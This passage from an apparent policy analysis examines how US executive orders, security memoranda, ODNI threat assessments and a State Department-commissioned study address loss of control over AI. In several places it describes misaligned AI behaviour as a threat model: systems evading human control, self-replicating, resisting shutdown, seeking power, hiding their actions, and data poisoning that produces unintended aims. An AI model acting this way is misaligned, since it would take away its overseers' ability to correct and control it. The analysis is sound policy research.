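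The 2023 order's phrase about evading human control still applied under NSM-25, although the memorandum does not repeat it. Biden adopted the earlier order's definitions and told the AI Safety Institute to write guidance on risks from "dual-use foundation models", a term whose 2023 definition includes the phrase. A reader who compared only the wording of the two documents would wrongly conclude that Biden had dropped the phrase within a year.

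### What the Trump administration removed and kept in 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the day he took office, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It was one of 78 items, listed between one on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. Trump justified the list as a whole by saying that the previous administration had embedded "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" in government. Nothing in the rescission order suggests that anyone had considered Order 14110's clause on evading control and rejected it.

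Three days later, Trump gave reasons specific to AI in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wanted to remove barriers to innovation and have AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind only the measures that obstructed his policy.

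NSM-25 was not among the 78 items. Trump gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind, but he did not formally rescind NSM-25 until June 2026. It therefore remained formally in force for more than 16 months, with definitions from an order that had been revoked. Its first deadline for testing models for autonomous behavior fell three months into Trump's term, and outsiders would struggle to find out what happened. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

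The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, praised Trump for rescinding an order that had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". But it kept the AI Safety Institute, now renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for the risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The recommendation covered the first two examples from Biden's 2023 definition, with explosives added, but left out the third, evading human control.

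Elsewhere, however, the plan describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and says this makes their behavior hard to predict. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a program on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), "AI control systems" and resistance to attack. "Control" here must mean control of the AI itself, since the program addresses developers' inability to explain or predict what their models do. The legal think tank LawAI welcomed the passage and judged the proposed research useful for the security of frontier AI.

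The stated purpose was to make AI usable where lives are at stake. An official could want that because an unpredictable model might act against its operators, or simply because commanders won't rely on a tool that fails at random. The plan's proposals on responding to AI incidents are ambiguous in the same way, because they cover what to do "if systems fail", whatever the cause. All these were recommendations without deadlines, so they only partly count as taskings.

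### The June 2026 order on frontier models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. After consulting others, the NSA director would decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes compulsory licensing.

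Almost every clause of the order concerns hacking. Its policy is to harden computer systems "against external threats". Agencies also had to find and patch software flaws and hire cybersecurity specialists. Trump mentioned AI agents only to tell the attorney general to prosecute people who use them to steal data. He did not refer to systems that deceive their operators, copy themselves or act on their own aims, and the word "control" does not appear in the operative text.

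The bargaining over the order supports the same reading. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing. The draft had allowed up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The other notable change BGR found was the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials consulted. Defense One described the outcome in its headline, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The negotiators seem to have argued about how long the government could examine a model and which officials would be consulted. These accounts give no sign that anyone proposed looking for misalignment.

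Reading the primary text helps here too, because the commentary contains minor errors, and even smaller ones can change the outcome of a clause-by-clause argument. Klare describes the review as taking place before public release, as does *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a collection of Atlantic Council reactions by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues. In the signed order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which can be well before the public gets the model. One of the Atlantic Council's contributors also quotes a ban on "code-audits" that is not in the signed text. Klare dates the later memorandum to June 6, but the official catalog entry for the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gives June 5.

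Outsiders cannot check what the NSA chose to measure, because the benchmarks are classified. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the administration had still not published its AI framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the White House presented a newer directive on September 29, when the vice president stressed working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The phrase "super intelligence" in a title shows only what the drafters wanted to call the subject, and is not an admission that AI could escape human control. The grade depends on whether any clause names that danger and assigns an office to deal with it.

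### What NSPM-11 means by "control"

Three days after the June order, Trump signed NSPM-11, which replaced NSM-25. It is not addressed to Commerce, which had housed the testing for autonomy. The memorandum has no list of AI risks like Biden's, and the word "safety", which is in the title of NSM-25, does not appear in it. It uses "control" and related words in several places, but not always with the same meaning.

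The White House text requires all AI that the security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines these terms, which the fact sheet quoted earlier left somewhat unclear. Controllability means being able to watch how a system operates and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action" when necessary. Steerability means being able to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Neither term is in NSM-25. These clauses are clearly about control of the AI itself, and a system that is unsteerable in this sense is very close to a misaligned one.

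The next sentence contains the ban, mentioned earlier, on outsiders disabling or modifying military AI. The ban is about control over suppliers, and its wording is ambiguous in an important way. The words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" may limit the whole ban or only the part about modifying systems. If they limit the whole ban, a developer could keep a way to switch off a misbehaving model and use it with permission, but if they limit only the part about modifying, the developer is not allowed to have such a switch at all. The White House fact sheet supports the first reading, because its summary applies the prior approval condition to disabling as well.

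The clause on autonomous weapons requires the Secretary of War to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Trump defined that chain as a succession of individuals who exercise authority, so the main concern is probably which humans decide on the use of force, though a system that disobeyed its commander would also violate the clause. The opening section's remark that America's competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" also concerns how people use weapons and surveillance. It flatters the United States, so it is weak evidence that officials are worried about anything.

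The order to end contracts applies to any company with a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the policies in section 2, one of which is that systems be controllable. In principle, an agency could use it against a company that kept delivering models that ignored commands to stop. Most commentators, with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in mind, read the order more narrowly, as aimed at suppliers that restrict what the government may do. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

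The tasks assigned to agencies do less to support the demand for controllable systems. Trump told agencies to "prioritize" research on steerability and controllability, but he named no lead office and set no deadline for this research. He gave the Pentagon (through the NSA) and ODNI 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The policy section says testing should assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, a list that includes only reliability from the four required properties. The new methods may cover controllability and steerability, but the published text doesn't require them to.

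The memorandum defines "AI incident response", which covers technical malfunctions as well as attacks, but never uses the term. Perhaps an office cut the passage that used it, or moved it to the classified annex that Trump ordered to be produced within 90 days. In either case, someone once planned to tell agencies what to do when an AI system fails, and the public can't see whether that is still the plan.

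### The directives side by side

The grades in the table apply only to passages about control of the AI itself, not to clauses about hackers, suppliers or the use of weapons, however forceful those clauses are.

| Directive | 1. Human control mentioned | 2. AI system named as a danger | 3. Office tasked | 4. Money and staff | 5. Something given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Yes | Yes, in a definition | Yes: Commerce, 90 days, reports covering self-replication | No | No |
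| NSM-25 (October 2024) | Yes | Yes, as "system autonomy" | Yes: AI Safety Institute, 180 days | No | No |
| Revocation and follow-up order (January 2025) | No | No | No; the 2023 tasks lose their basis | No | No |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Yes | Partly: hard to predict | Partly: DARPA, no deadline | No amount given | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | No | No | No; the tasks concern cyber risk | No | No |
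| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Yes | Implied at most | Partly: all agencies, no deadline | No amount given | No |

The empty columns on the right are weak evidence of what officials believe. A president can order work in a directive but depends on Congress for the money, and both NSM-25 and NSPM-11 are "subject to the availability of appropriations". For example, the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the information clearinghouse it was supposed to lead under the cyber provisions of Executive Order 14409. Level 3 is therefore about the highest score this kind of document can get.

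On this scale, the two Biden directives rank above the Trump ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the White House grew less worried about loss of control after January 2025.

### Does a deleted clause show a changed belief?

The best argument that Trump's staff considered loss of control and decided it was not worth testing for is that they dropped it selectively. In 2023 Biden listed evading human control alongside weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The Action Plan kept testing for only the last two. If the aim had been only to erase Biden's work, the plan would have dropped all three. If the objection had been only to regulation, the plan could have made testing for evasion voluntary, as it did for the others. Trump then replaced NSM-25 and did not carry over its tests for autonomy.

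The case against starts with how the deletion happened. A new president from the other party was always likely to revoke a signature order of his predecessor, and this one was revoked in a batch of 78. He cited bureaucracy and ideology. The White House fact sheet likewise criticizes NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors, although Biden had asked in that memorandum for procurement rules that would give the government a wide range of AI systems. The stated reasons look like political argument and don't mention whether AI can escape control.

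The audience also changed. Executive Order 14110 was partly an instruction to AI companies, whose models the government wanted to know about, so it made sense to list the dangers that would bring a model within its scope. NSPM-11 is mainly an instruction to buyers and users. Buyers specify the qualities a product must have, and a buyer worried about uncontrollable systems would ask for a controllable one. Much of the apparent loss between 2023 and 2026 could be due to the change from listing hazards to specifying requirements.

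A reader can weigh this evidence with illustrative likelihood ratios, starting from even odds that Trump's White House thought loss of control less dangerous than Biden's did. The revocation was likely in any case, say 95% if the hypothesis is true and 90% if it is false, which gives a ratio of 1.06. Dropping evasion while keeping the neighboring risks is stronger evidence, perhaps 60% against 30%, or a ratio of 2. But a White House that cared less would also be less likely to ask for research on control in the Action Plan and again in NSPM-11. If that is 30% against 60%, the ratio is 0.5. Multiplying the three ratios together moves the probability from 50% to about 51%.

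Another reader could reasonably choose figures that move the estimate further in either direction. But only very unusual figures would make the revocation itself, the event commentators mention most, change the estimate much. Even a strong result would apply only to the people around the two presidents. Career staff at the NSA and the Pentagon served under both, and a different president's signature is no evidence of whether they changed their minds.

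### Was the caution of 2026 about misalignment or hacking?

It helps to check whether the government became more cautious in June 2026 before asking what it feared. Most of the new caution is in the executive order, which created a check on new models. Klare also counts the June memorandum as part of a cautious turn, but it is mostly about speed, as Small Wars Journal pointed out. EPIC objects that Trump "pays lip service" in the memorandum to constitutional rights and privacy, so the guardrails EPIC has in mind protect citizens from surveillance and have little to do with rogue AI.

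The case that misalignment worried officials starts with Klare, who lists evidence that advanced models had gone rogue and circumvented their programmers' limits among the developments that made the administration think again. NSPM-11's definition of steerability shows that someone in the White House was thinking about a system's internal behavior and objectives. The executive order's focus on cyber risk is consistent with this concern, because a model that can break into well-defended computers could use the same skill to escape from its developer's. An official who feared escape might well start by measuring hacking ability. It would also be easier to win support for work on cyber risk from offices that disagreed about everything else.

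The simpler reading is that the order is about hacking, and the text supports this directly. The NSA measures cyber capabilities, and the remaining tasks are to patch software and catch criminals. The timing also fits, since Anthropic had recently revealed that its Claude Mythos model was highly proficient at finding flaws in computer code. deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues repeatedly cite Mythos as the prompt for the order, and one of them puts the gap between the model's announcement and a coordinated government response at roughly two months. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

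Klare's evidence for the other motive is weaker. He cites no official who gave rogue behavior as a reason for either directive. The one person he quotes on the changing politics runs an advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI Action, and was speaking in February, months before Trump signed. They mention concern about advanced AI "without safeguards", which could equally refer to misuse.

The design of the review also fits a concern about hacking better than one about misalignment. Developers give access shortly before a model is released to its first outside users, when criminals and foreign spies might begin to get hold of it. A misaligned model could do harm earlier, while its developer was still testing it or using it internally. Officials who mainly feared that would want access during training and would want to know whether the model hides its actions or resists correction.

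So Executive Order 14409 is good evidence that officials feared AI-enabled hacking, but very little evidence that they feared misalignment. The most detailed provisions on control in NSPM-11 reflect a fear of suppliers, which the dispute with Anthropic explains well. But fear of hackers or suppliers doesn't explain its clauses on steerability and controllability. Officials would write those only if it seemed possible that a system might not do what its operators wanted, whether because it malfunctioned or because it had aims of its own. The clauses therefore show that officials believe loss of control is possible, at least in its milder forms, but not how likely or serious they think it is. The testing methods that Trump ordered from the NSA and ODNI could reveal more if the government ever publishes them. If they require a test of whether a model conceals its actions or obeys a command to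 stop, that would be the first tasking since NSM-25 that is clearly about the AI itself, and the first to give that job to the security agencies.

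## Reading intelligence threat assessments

Intelligence agencies write assessments to tell leaders what is true, so these ought to be a better guide to what officials believe than presidential directives, which are instructions to agencies. The main public example in the United States is the Annual Threat Assessment, which ODNI publishes each spring. The March 2026 edition contains two sentences about keeping AI under control, and readers have drawn very different conclusions from them.

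### Who writes the Annual Threat Assessment

Congress made the report compulsory in December 2020. The Director of National Intelligence must send four congressional committees an assessment of worldwide threats to American security by the first Monday in February each year. The director must coordinate the assessment with the heads of the intelligence agencies. It must be unclassified, and the director may add a classified annex only to protect intelligence sources and methods. The committees can also call the director to testify in public and then in a closed session.

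The agencies therefore publish an assessment every year, whether or not they have anything new to warn about. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts within ODNI, compiles it. In 2025, ODNI called the assessment an "official, coordinated evaluation" and said the council had consulted outside experts. In 2026, ODNI dropped the word "coordinated" and the mention of outside experts, though it still said the council had worked with every intelligence agency. The change in wording may mean nothing, since the law still requires coordination. But because ODNI no longer mentions outside experts, it is a little less likely that the sentences on control came from AI specialists outside government.

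### The AI section of the 2026 edition

AI gets about a page in the chapter on technology. Two of the section's 15 sentences concern control.

The first comes early, where ODNI defines AI as a technology that lets machines simulate human abilities, including autonomy, and notes that global interest in it shows no sign of slowing. The next sentence begins with "However" and says it is essential that humans "maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". Control over how people use AI is mostly about misuse, while control of the machines is about the AI system itself, which ODNI would hardly have needed to mention separately if misuse had been its only concern. But ODNI did not specify which machines it meant, who should control them or what would happen if control failed. This passage is level 1 on the scale of commitment.

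The section then covers competition with other powers and what AI can do. Militaries have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. It could help design weapons, shape cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous, and it helps intelligence analysts make sense of huge datasets. In the section's second sentence about control, ODNI warns that the dangers of "these applications" "require careful human engineering" to limit the risk from the AI's autonomy before they are widely used.

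Defense One's reading of this as a warning about autonomy in warfare is too narrow, because the sentence just before it is about intelligence analysis. An AI system that sorts intercepted messages controls no weapons, but it could still mislead its users or go beyond its task. The drafters may not have noticed how much "these applications" covered, but they did identify the AI's autonomy as a source of risk, and they gave the job of reducing it to engineers rather than lawyers or commanders. That barely qualifies for level 2, which is about as high as an assessment can score, since analysts cannot give other offices orders or money.

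The last five sentences are about advanced chips and China, which aims to replace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030.

### What Gabbard added in her testimony

Gabbard presented the assessment to the Senate on March 18 and to the House the next day. She told both that humans had to remain in control of how AI is used and of machines that might "autonomously violate" American interests "across all domains". This went further than the written text, which mentions the need to control the machines but not that they might be a threat.

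Her words fit a machine that acts without anyone's direction better than they fit enemy drones. She could conceivably have meant drones, because she turned to the battlefield moments later. But a Chinese drone that attacks an American ship on orders is already under human control, so calling for humans to remain in control would not address that threat. Her remark is a clearer case of level 2 than anything in the written AI section.

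It is less clear whose view this was. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Gabbard (2026) repeated her disclaimer that the briefing "does not represent my personal views or opinions". Taken literally, that would make the sentence the view of all 18 intelligence agencies. However, the agencies are known to have worked on the written version, which is milder, and outsiders do not know how many of them reviewed the speech.

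In the Senate, Gabbard introduced her sentence about AI's rapid progress with "The IC assesses", meaning the intelligence community, but she left the phrase out of the next sentence, on control. The omission is only a weak clue to whose view that sentence expresses, because she also left the phrase out of routine statements, such as one calling North Korea's cyber program "sophisticated and agile". It is safest to attribute the sentence on control to the director's office. It appeared again in nearly identical form on the second day, which suggests that it was scripted, but the repetition doesn't count as a second piece of evidence.

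### When human control first appears

| Edition | Where AI appears | AI dangers in those passages | Human control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Technology section | Technology spreading faster than governments can manage | Not mentioned |
| 2024 | Technology section, and a passage on repression | Deepfakes, computer viruses, chemical weapons, repression | Not mentioned |
| 2025 | Chapters on China and Russia | Rivals' surveillance, deception and military use | Not mentioned |
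| 2026 | Technology chapter | Rivals' progress, battlefield use, autonomy | Two sentences |

The 2023 and 2024 editions of the US government's Annual Threat Assessment had technology sections, so the drafters had somewhere to discuss loss of control before 2026. The think tank BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* nevertheless describes the government's 2026 edition as the first with a dedicated section on technological challenges.

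In 2023, ODNI came close to discussing loss of control when it warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could shape norms, protect privacy and "prevent dangerous outcomes". ODNI (2024) used a similar sentence but left out the dangerous outcomes and mentioned only norms on civil liberties, privacy and ethics. It then listed some "unintended consequences" of progress in AI, including deepfakes, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. Developers may not intend any of these, but in each case somebody would probably be using the AI to do harm, so they are examples of misuse rather than loss of control.

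The 2025 edition is a poor place to look for loss of control because ODNI organized its threats "by actor or perpetrator", and an AI system that escapes its developer's control may have no perpetrator. The edition discussed AI mainly as something China and Russia were using. Gabbard's prepared testimony for that year, which ODNI published, mentions AI once, in a list of industries in which China wants to compete.

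The 2026 edition was organized by type of threat and by region, which brought back a technology chapter and made room for a sentence about control. The format alone doesn't explain the sentence, because the 2023 and 2024 editions also had room for one and didn't include it. A change of administration doesn't explain it either, because Gabbard presented both the 2025 and 2026 editions. The drafters may have been reacting to more capable AI agents or to the public debate, or one of them may have cared about the subject.

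ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) should have made this easier to work out, because it tells analysts to state how their major judgments differ from earlier published ones, or to say that they are covering a topic for the first time. The AI section has no such note. The drafters may have neglected the rule, but the wording of the two control sentences suggests that they did not regard those sentences as major judgments.

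### Forecasts and instructions

Intelligence analysts use words like "probably" in a technical sense. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, a founder of the agency's approach to estimates, explained why they need such words. In one of his examples, a briefer describes an airfield from aerial photographs. Every visible aircraft is military and the buildings resemble those at known military bases, but this evidence makes it only about 90% certain that the airfield is military. The briefer therefore needs a qualifier to convey the remaining doubt.

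ODNI now gives each qualifier a range:

| Approved terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

A confidence level describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are, which is separate from how likely the event is. For example, an analyst could judge an event unlikely and have high confidence in that judgment. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

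When ODNI wrote in 2026 that foreign hackers "almost certainly" will continue their attacks, it meant a probability of at least 95%. In 2025, it used the same term for its judgment that China has a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power. It also judged that the Chinese military "probably" plans to use large language models for deception, which means a probability of 55% to 80%. The scale that defines these terms doesn't include words like "may" and "could", so Gabbard's remark about machines that "may threaten" Americans is compatible with almost any probability.

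Neither of the control sentences in the 2026 assessment has a likelihood term. Their key words are "essential" and "require", so they are statements about what people ought to do. Someone can think a precaution is essential without expecting the accident it guards against, just as a bank manager may insist on locking the vault every night while thinking a burglary very unlikely.

Prescriptions are slightly out of place in threat assessments. The standards tell analysts not to shape their assessments to advocate a policy, and "humans should stay in control" is a policy, though an uncontroversial one. Such a bland statement also gets through clearance easily.

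The whole technology chapter, including its section on quantum computing, uses none of the approved likelihood terms, so their absence doesn't show that the drafters were avoiding a forecast about loss of control in particular. The 2025 passages did use these terms, probably because they were about foreign governments' plans, which is the sort of question intelligence agencies are set up to answer.

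Even a proper forecast would need careful reading. If a future edition said "A foreign military is unlikely to lose control of an advanced AI system during the next year," that would mean a chance of 20% to 45% on ODNI's scale, which is less reassuring than many readers would assume. The scale also goes no lower than 1%, so an analyst who put the annual risk of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 would have no approved term for it. However, the standards do tell analysts to consider alternative outcomes when unlikely events could have severe effects.

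The next edition is due by February 1, 2027, though the last two came out in March. A statement about AI autonomy that includes a likelihood term, such as "likely" or "unlikely", would be more informative than another sentence about the importance of human control.

### Homeland Security's five problems

The Department of Homeland Security publishes its own threat assessment. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, summarizes the 2025 edition, in which the department described AI as "adding layers of complexity" to existing threats. He counts five problems:

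- disinformation, deepfakes and election interference
- cyber operations and financial crime
- violent extremists' use of AI, including for radicalization
- the spread of chemical and biological knowledge
- people breaking AI systems' safety controls or poisoning their training data

None of these is an AI system acting on its own aims. The last comes closest, because someone who poisons training data could produce a model that pursues aims its developers never intended. That fits the definition of misalignment, and the model's operators might then lose control of it. But the danger starts with a human attacker, whom a homeland security department would try to stop.

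The file is dated September 30, 2024, so the department finished its 2025 assessment before President Biden signed NSM-25. The assessment is reasonable evidence of how the department publicly described AI risks at that time, but poor evidence of what its officials believed two years later.

### Do the agencies see AI only as a magnifier of old threats?

Klippenstein, a journalist who covers national security, used both assessments in September 2026 to argue that fears of an AI apocalypse are overblown. He thinks most participants in the debate stand to benefit from the positions they take. AI companies get attention from frightening predictions and might gain from rules that only they can afford to follow, while some of their critics have a stake in models that anyone can download. He trusts the intelligence agencies more, and writes that in their view "AI simply magnifies threats that are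 already there."

Klippenstein's argument is stronger than a simple appeal to silence because he points out that the agencies are "far from immune to threat inflation", so they might be expected to exaggerate a frightening new danger. Yet he finds only three short sentences about AI's dangers in the whole 2026 assessment, with "No human extinction, no superintelligence, no machine uprising." He suggests that the public should take notice when even institutions that benefit from alarm are not raising it.

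He is right that the published assessment does not predict any of those things. But two of the three sentences he quotes are about control of the machines and the risk of AI autonomy, and neither describes an old threat that AI makes worse. His summary also leaves out Gabbard's remark about machines that act autonomously and the introduction to the technology chapter, where ODNI says that AI and quantum technologies "open up new risks". The texts suggest that the agencies had much more to say about rivals and weapons than about loss of control, but they don't support the claim that the agencies see AI *only* as something that magnifies existing threats.

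The incentive to exaggerate also depends on the threat. Agencies that compete for money to watch China have good reason to stress Chinese AI. They have less reason to warn that AI might escape its operators' control, because they are adopting AI themselves and such a warning could slow that adoption.

#### The one-year horizon

By the earlier arithmetic, if a report about the coming year omits loss of control, that is weak evidence about longer-term fears. Klippenstein does not mention this limit. But the one-year focus doesn't fully explain the omission, because ODNI also includes threats where attention now "may help head off greater threats in the future". The same chapter devotes several paragraphs to quantum computers that could break today's encryption, though no country has built one yet. ODNI explains what such a machine would do and which data it would expose, and admits that the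 timing is unclear. It could have covered loss of control the same way but didn't.

#### The focus on foreign threats

Intelligence agencies mostly collect information about foreigners. ODNI says the United States leads in AI innovation, so a system that escaped control could well be American, and foreign intelligence analysts do not normally judge whether an American company can control its models. But the law refers to "worldwide threats" and does not require a hostile actor. The 2026 edition mentions that advances in biotechnology could lead to the accidental release of pathogens, and earlier editions covered extreme weather and disease.

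A focus on foreigners also can't explain why the AI section leaves out the possibility that China might lose control of its own systems. That would be a foreign danger, and intelligence agencies are better placed than most to study it. This omission supports Klippenstein more than any other gap in the section.

#### A topic that disappeared

Another omission shows that a topic's absence from an assessment can mislead readers. Defense One noted that neither the 2026 report nor the Senate hearing meaningfully mentioned AI's role in disinformation or election interference, topics that had been prominent two years earlier. At that time, the CIA's director said that extremists had used AI to make videos encouraging lone attackers, and the Director of National Intelligence said that Russia was using AI tools in its influence operations in Ukraine.

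There is little reason to think that the agencies had stopped seeing AI-generated propaganda as a threat by 2026. Defense One links its omission from the report to politics, since the Trump administration and its party had spent two years dismantling efforts against misinformation. No similar campaign is known to have kept loss of control out of the report. Even so, anyone who takes the report's silence on a risk as evidence of disbelief has to explain why the agencies would have changed their minds about deepfakes so quickly.

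#### The classified versions

ODNI offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting", but outsiders haven't seen it and can't tell whether analysts have written a long paper on rogue AI, written nothing, or concluded that the risk is negligible. The law gives a modest reason to doubt that the annual report hides a major warning, because the director may use a classified annex only to protect sources and methods, not to avoid alarming people. But that limit doesn't apply to the classified work that agencies produce outside the annual report. Even so, the head of Britain's MI5 has raised the subject of rogue AI in a public speech.

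#### Why the control sentences are there at all

The AI passages of the previous three editions contain nothing like these two phrases, so the drafters did not copy them from there, though they may still be stock phrases. The section on quantum computing, which nobody expects to act on its own, describes a serious danger to encrypted data but has no sentence about humans keeping control of the computers. So the drafters were not adding that reminder to every new technology, and someone evidently thought AI needed it.

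The people who drafted and cleared the assessment most likely considered some loss of control over AI possible and worth a sentence or two. The wording doesn't show how probable they thought it was, or whether they had in mind a faulty targeting program or something far worse.

Klippenstein's claim about priorities is better supported. The top concerns that ODNI lists for the American homeland include organized crime, drugs, migration, terrorism, competition between major powers and weapons of mass destruction, but not AI. The foreword also warns against treating every problem as equally important. But Gabbard told senators that the assessment followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, so the order of threats may reflect the White House's views as much as the analysts' own.

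## Reading risk reports that governments commission

Agencies write the annual threat assessment themselves, but governments also pay outsiders to study dangers, and outsiders can be much blunter about AI. In March 2024, TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* described a study for the State Department that warned of an "extinction-level threat to the human species". Later that year, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the Department of Homeland Security, found "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could happen within 30 years. Because outsiders wrote them, neither study shows whether diplomats or homeland security officials fear AI.

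When a government office commissions a risk report, it shows that somebody there thought the risk worth checking. The report's findings, which journalists usually quote, show only what the contractor thinks, and the office may or may not agree. If the office later acts on the findings, that shows somebody there took them seriously.

### How the State Department came to ask about misalignment

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had run an AI company, began briefing American officials on the risks of AI in 2021. They told TIME that many officials at the early briefings agreed the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. If that account is right, it helps explain why official texts of the period contain so little on the subject, since officials have no reason to write about a danger they consider another team's responsibility, even if they think it is real.

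In late 2021 the brothers found a willing office in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. The brothers' four-person firm, Gladstone AI, won the contract.

The tender for a commissioned report is better evidence of official thinking than the report itself. The U.S. State Department's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022) offered $250,000 for an assessment of the dangers of advanced AI, including "intentional and accidental negative outcomes including misalignment". That is level 2 on the scale of commitment, and the money is a small step towards level 4. ODNI published nothing comparable about controlling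 AI until more than three years later.

Bids closed on November 28, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the public excitement that followed can't explain the bureau's question about misalignment. The Harrises' briefings might explain it. According to VentureBeat, they were already teaching senior defense and national security officials about weaponization and loss of control a year before ChatGPT. The bureau may have picked up the word "misalignment" from the people who later won the award, though it was free to leave the word out. Borrowing the word would not be improper, but a reader who counts the tender and the report as two independent warnings may be counting the Harrises twice.

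### What Gladstone told the department

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) draws on 13 months of work and conversations with more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments and at AI companies, cloud providers and safety organizations. Mark Beall is a former Defense Department official. The firm delivered the 247-page report on February 26, 2024, and released it two weeks later.

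The report covers two kinds of risk, weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization mostly means misuse, such as an attacker using AI to design a biological weapon or stealing a model from its developer. Harris and colleagues define loss of control as a failure in which a future system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". This definition is close to the strict, permanent loss of control described earlier, so a system that staff could regain control of after a damaging week would not count.

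The argument for loss of control is mostly theoretical. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running and gains resources. A highly capable system will therefore tend to resist shutdown and seek power, even if nobody gave it those aims. If its goal also differs from what its developers wanted, they may be unable to correct it. The authors thought systems built with current techniques might behave this way by default.

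Some of the numbers in the report come from AI company staff. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* reports that Gladstone asked experts at leading AI companies to estimate the chance that an AI incident would lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and Gladstone warned that these were informal and probably biased. The estimates don't show what officials believed. The lack of such an incident in 2024 doesn't refute them, since even someone who said 20% thought the year would probably pass without one.

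Gladstone used "extinction-level" to describe the worst case for advanced AI in general, not for loss of control alone.

The recommendations were drastic:

- Congress should ban training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power.
- A new federal agency should license the training and deployment of models below that limit but above a lower one.
- The government should urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms for violations.
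- It should tighten controls on AI chips and pay for research on alignment.
- Agencies should draw up warning indicators and contingency plans for AI incidents.

Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ban on large training runs.

The first page carries a disclaimer that the authors' views "do not reflect" those of the State Department or the US government. A department official confirmed to Egan that the department had commissioned the study, and repeated the disclaimer. Government offices routinely put such disclaimers on contractors' work whether or not they agree with it, so this one is very weak evidence that the department disagreed. The White House responded to Egan by praising Biden's 2023 executive order, without accepting or rejecting the findings.

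Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that weapons experts from across the government attended workshops and looked for flaws in the firm's analysis and recommendations. Their objections would be much better evidence of what officials believe than the finished text, but the executive summary doesn't record them.

### What the bureau paid for next

The State Department did not answer when TIME asked whether the bureau had added AI to its list, so the department's later calls for bids are the next best evidence.

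| Call for bids | Money available | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $250,000 | Security risks of advanced AI, including misalignment |
| Spring 2024 | $2 million | Theft or diversion of AI systems that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction |
| Autumn 2024 | $4 million | Misuse of AI models that design molecules |

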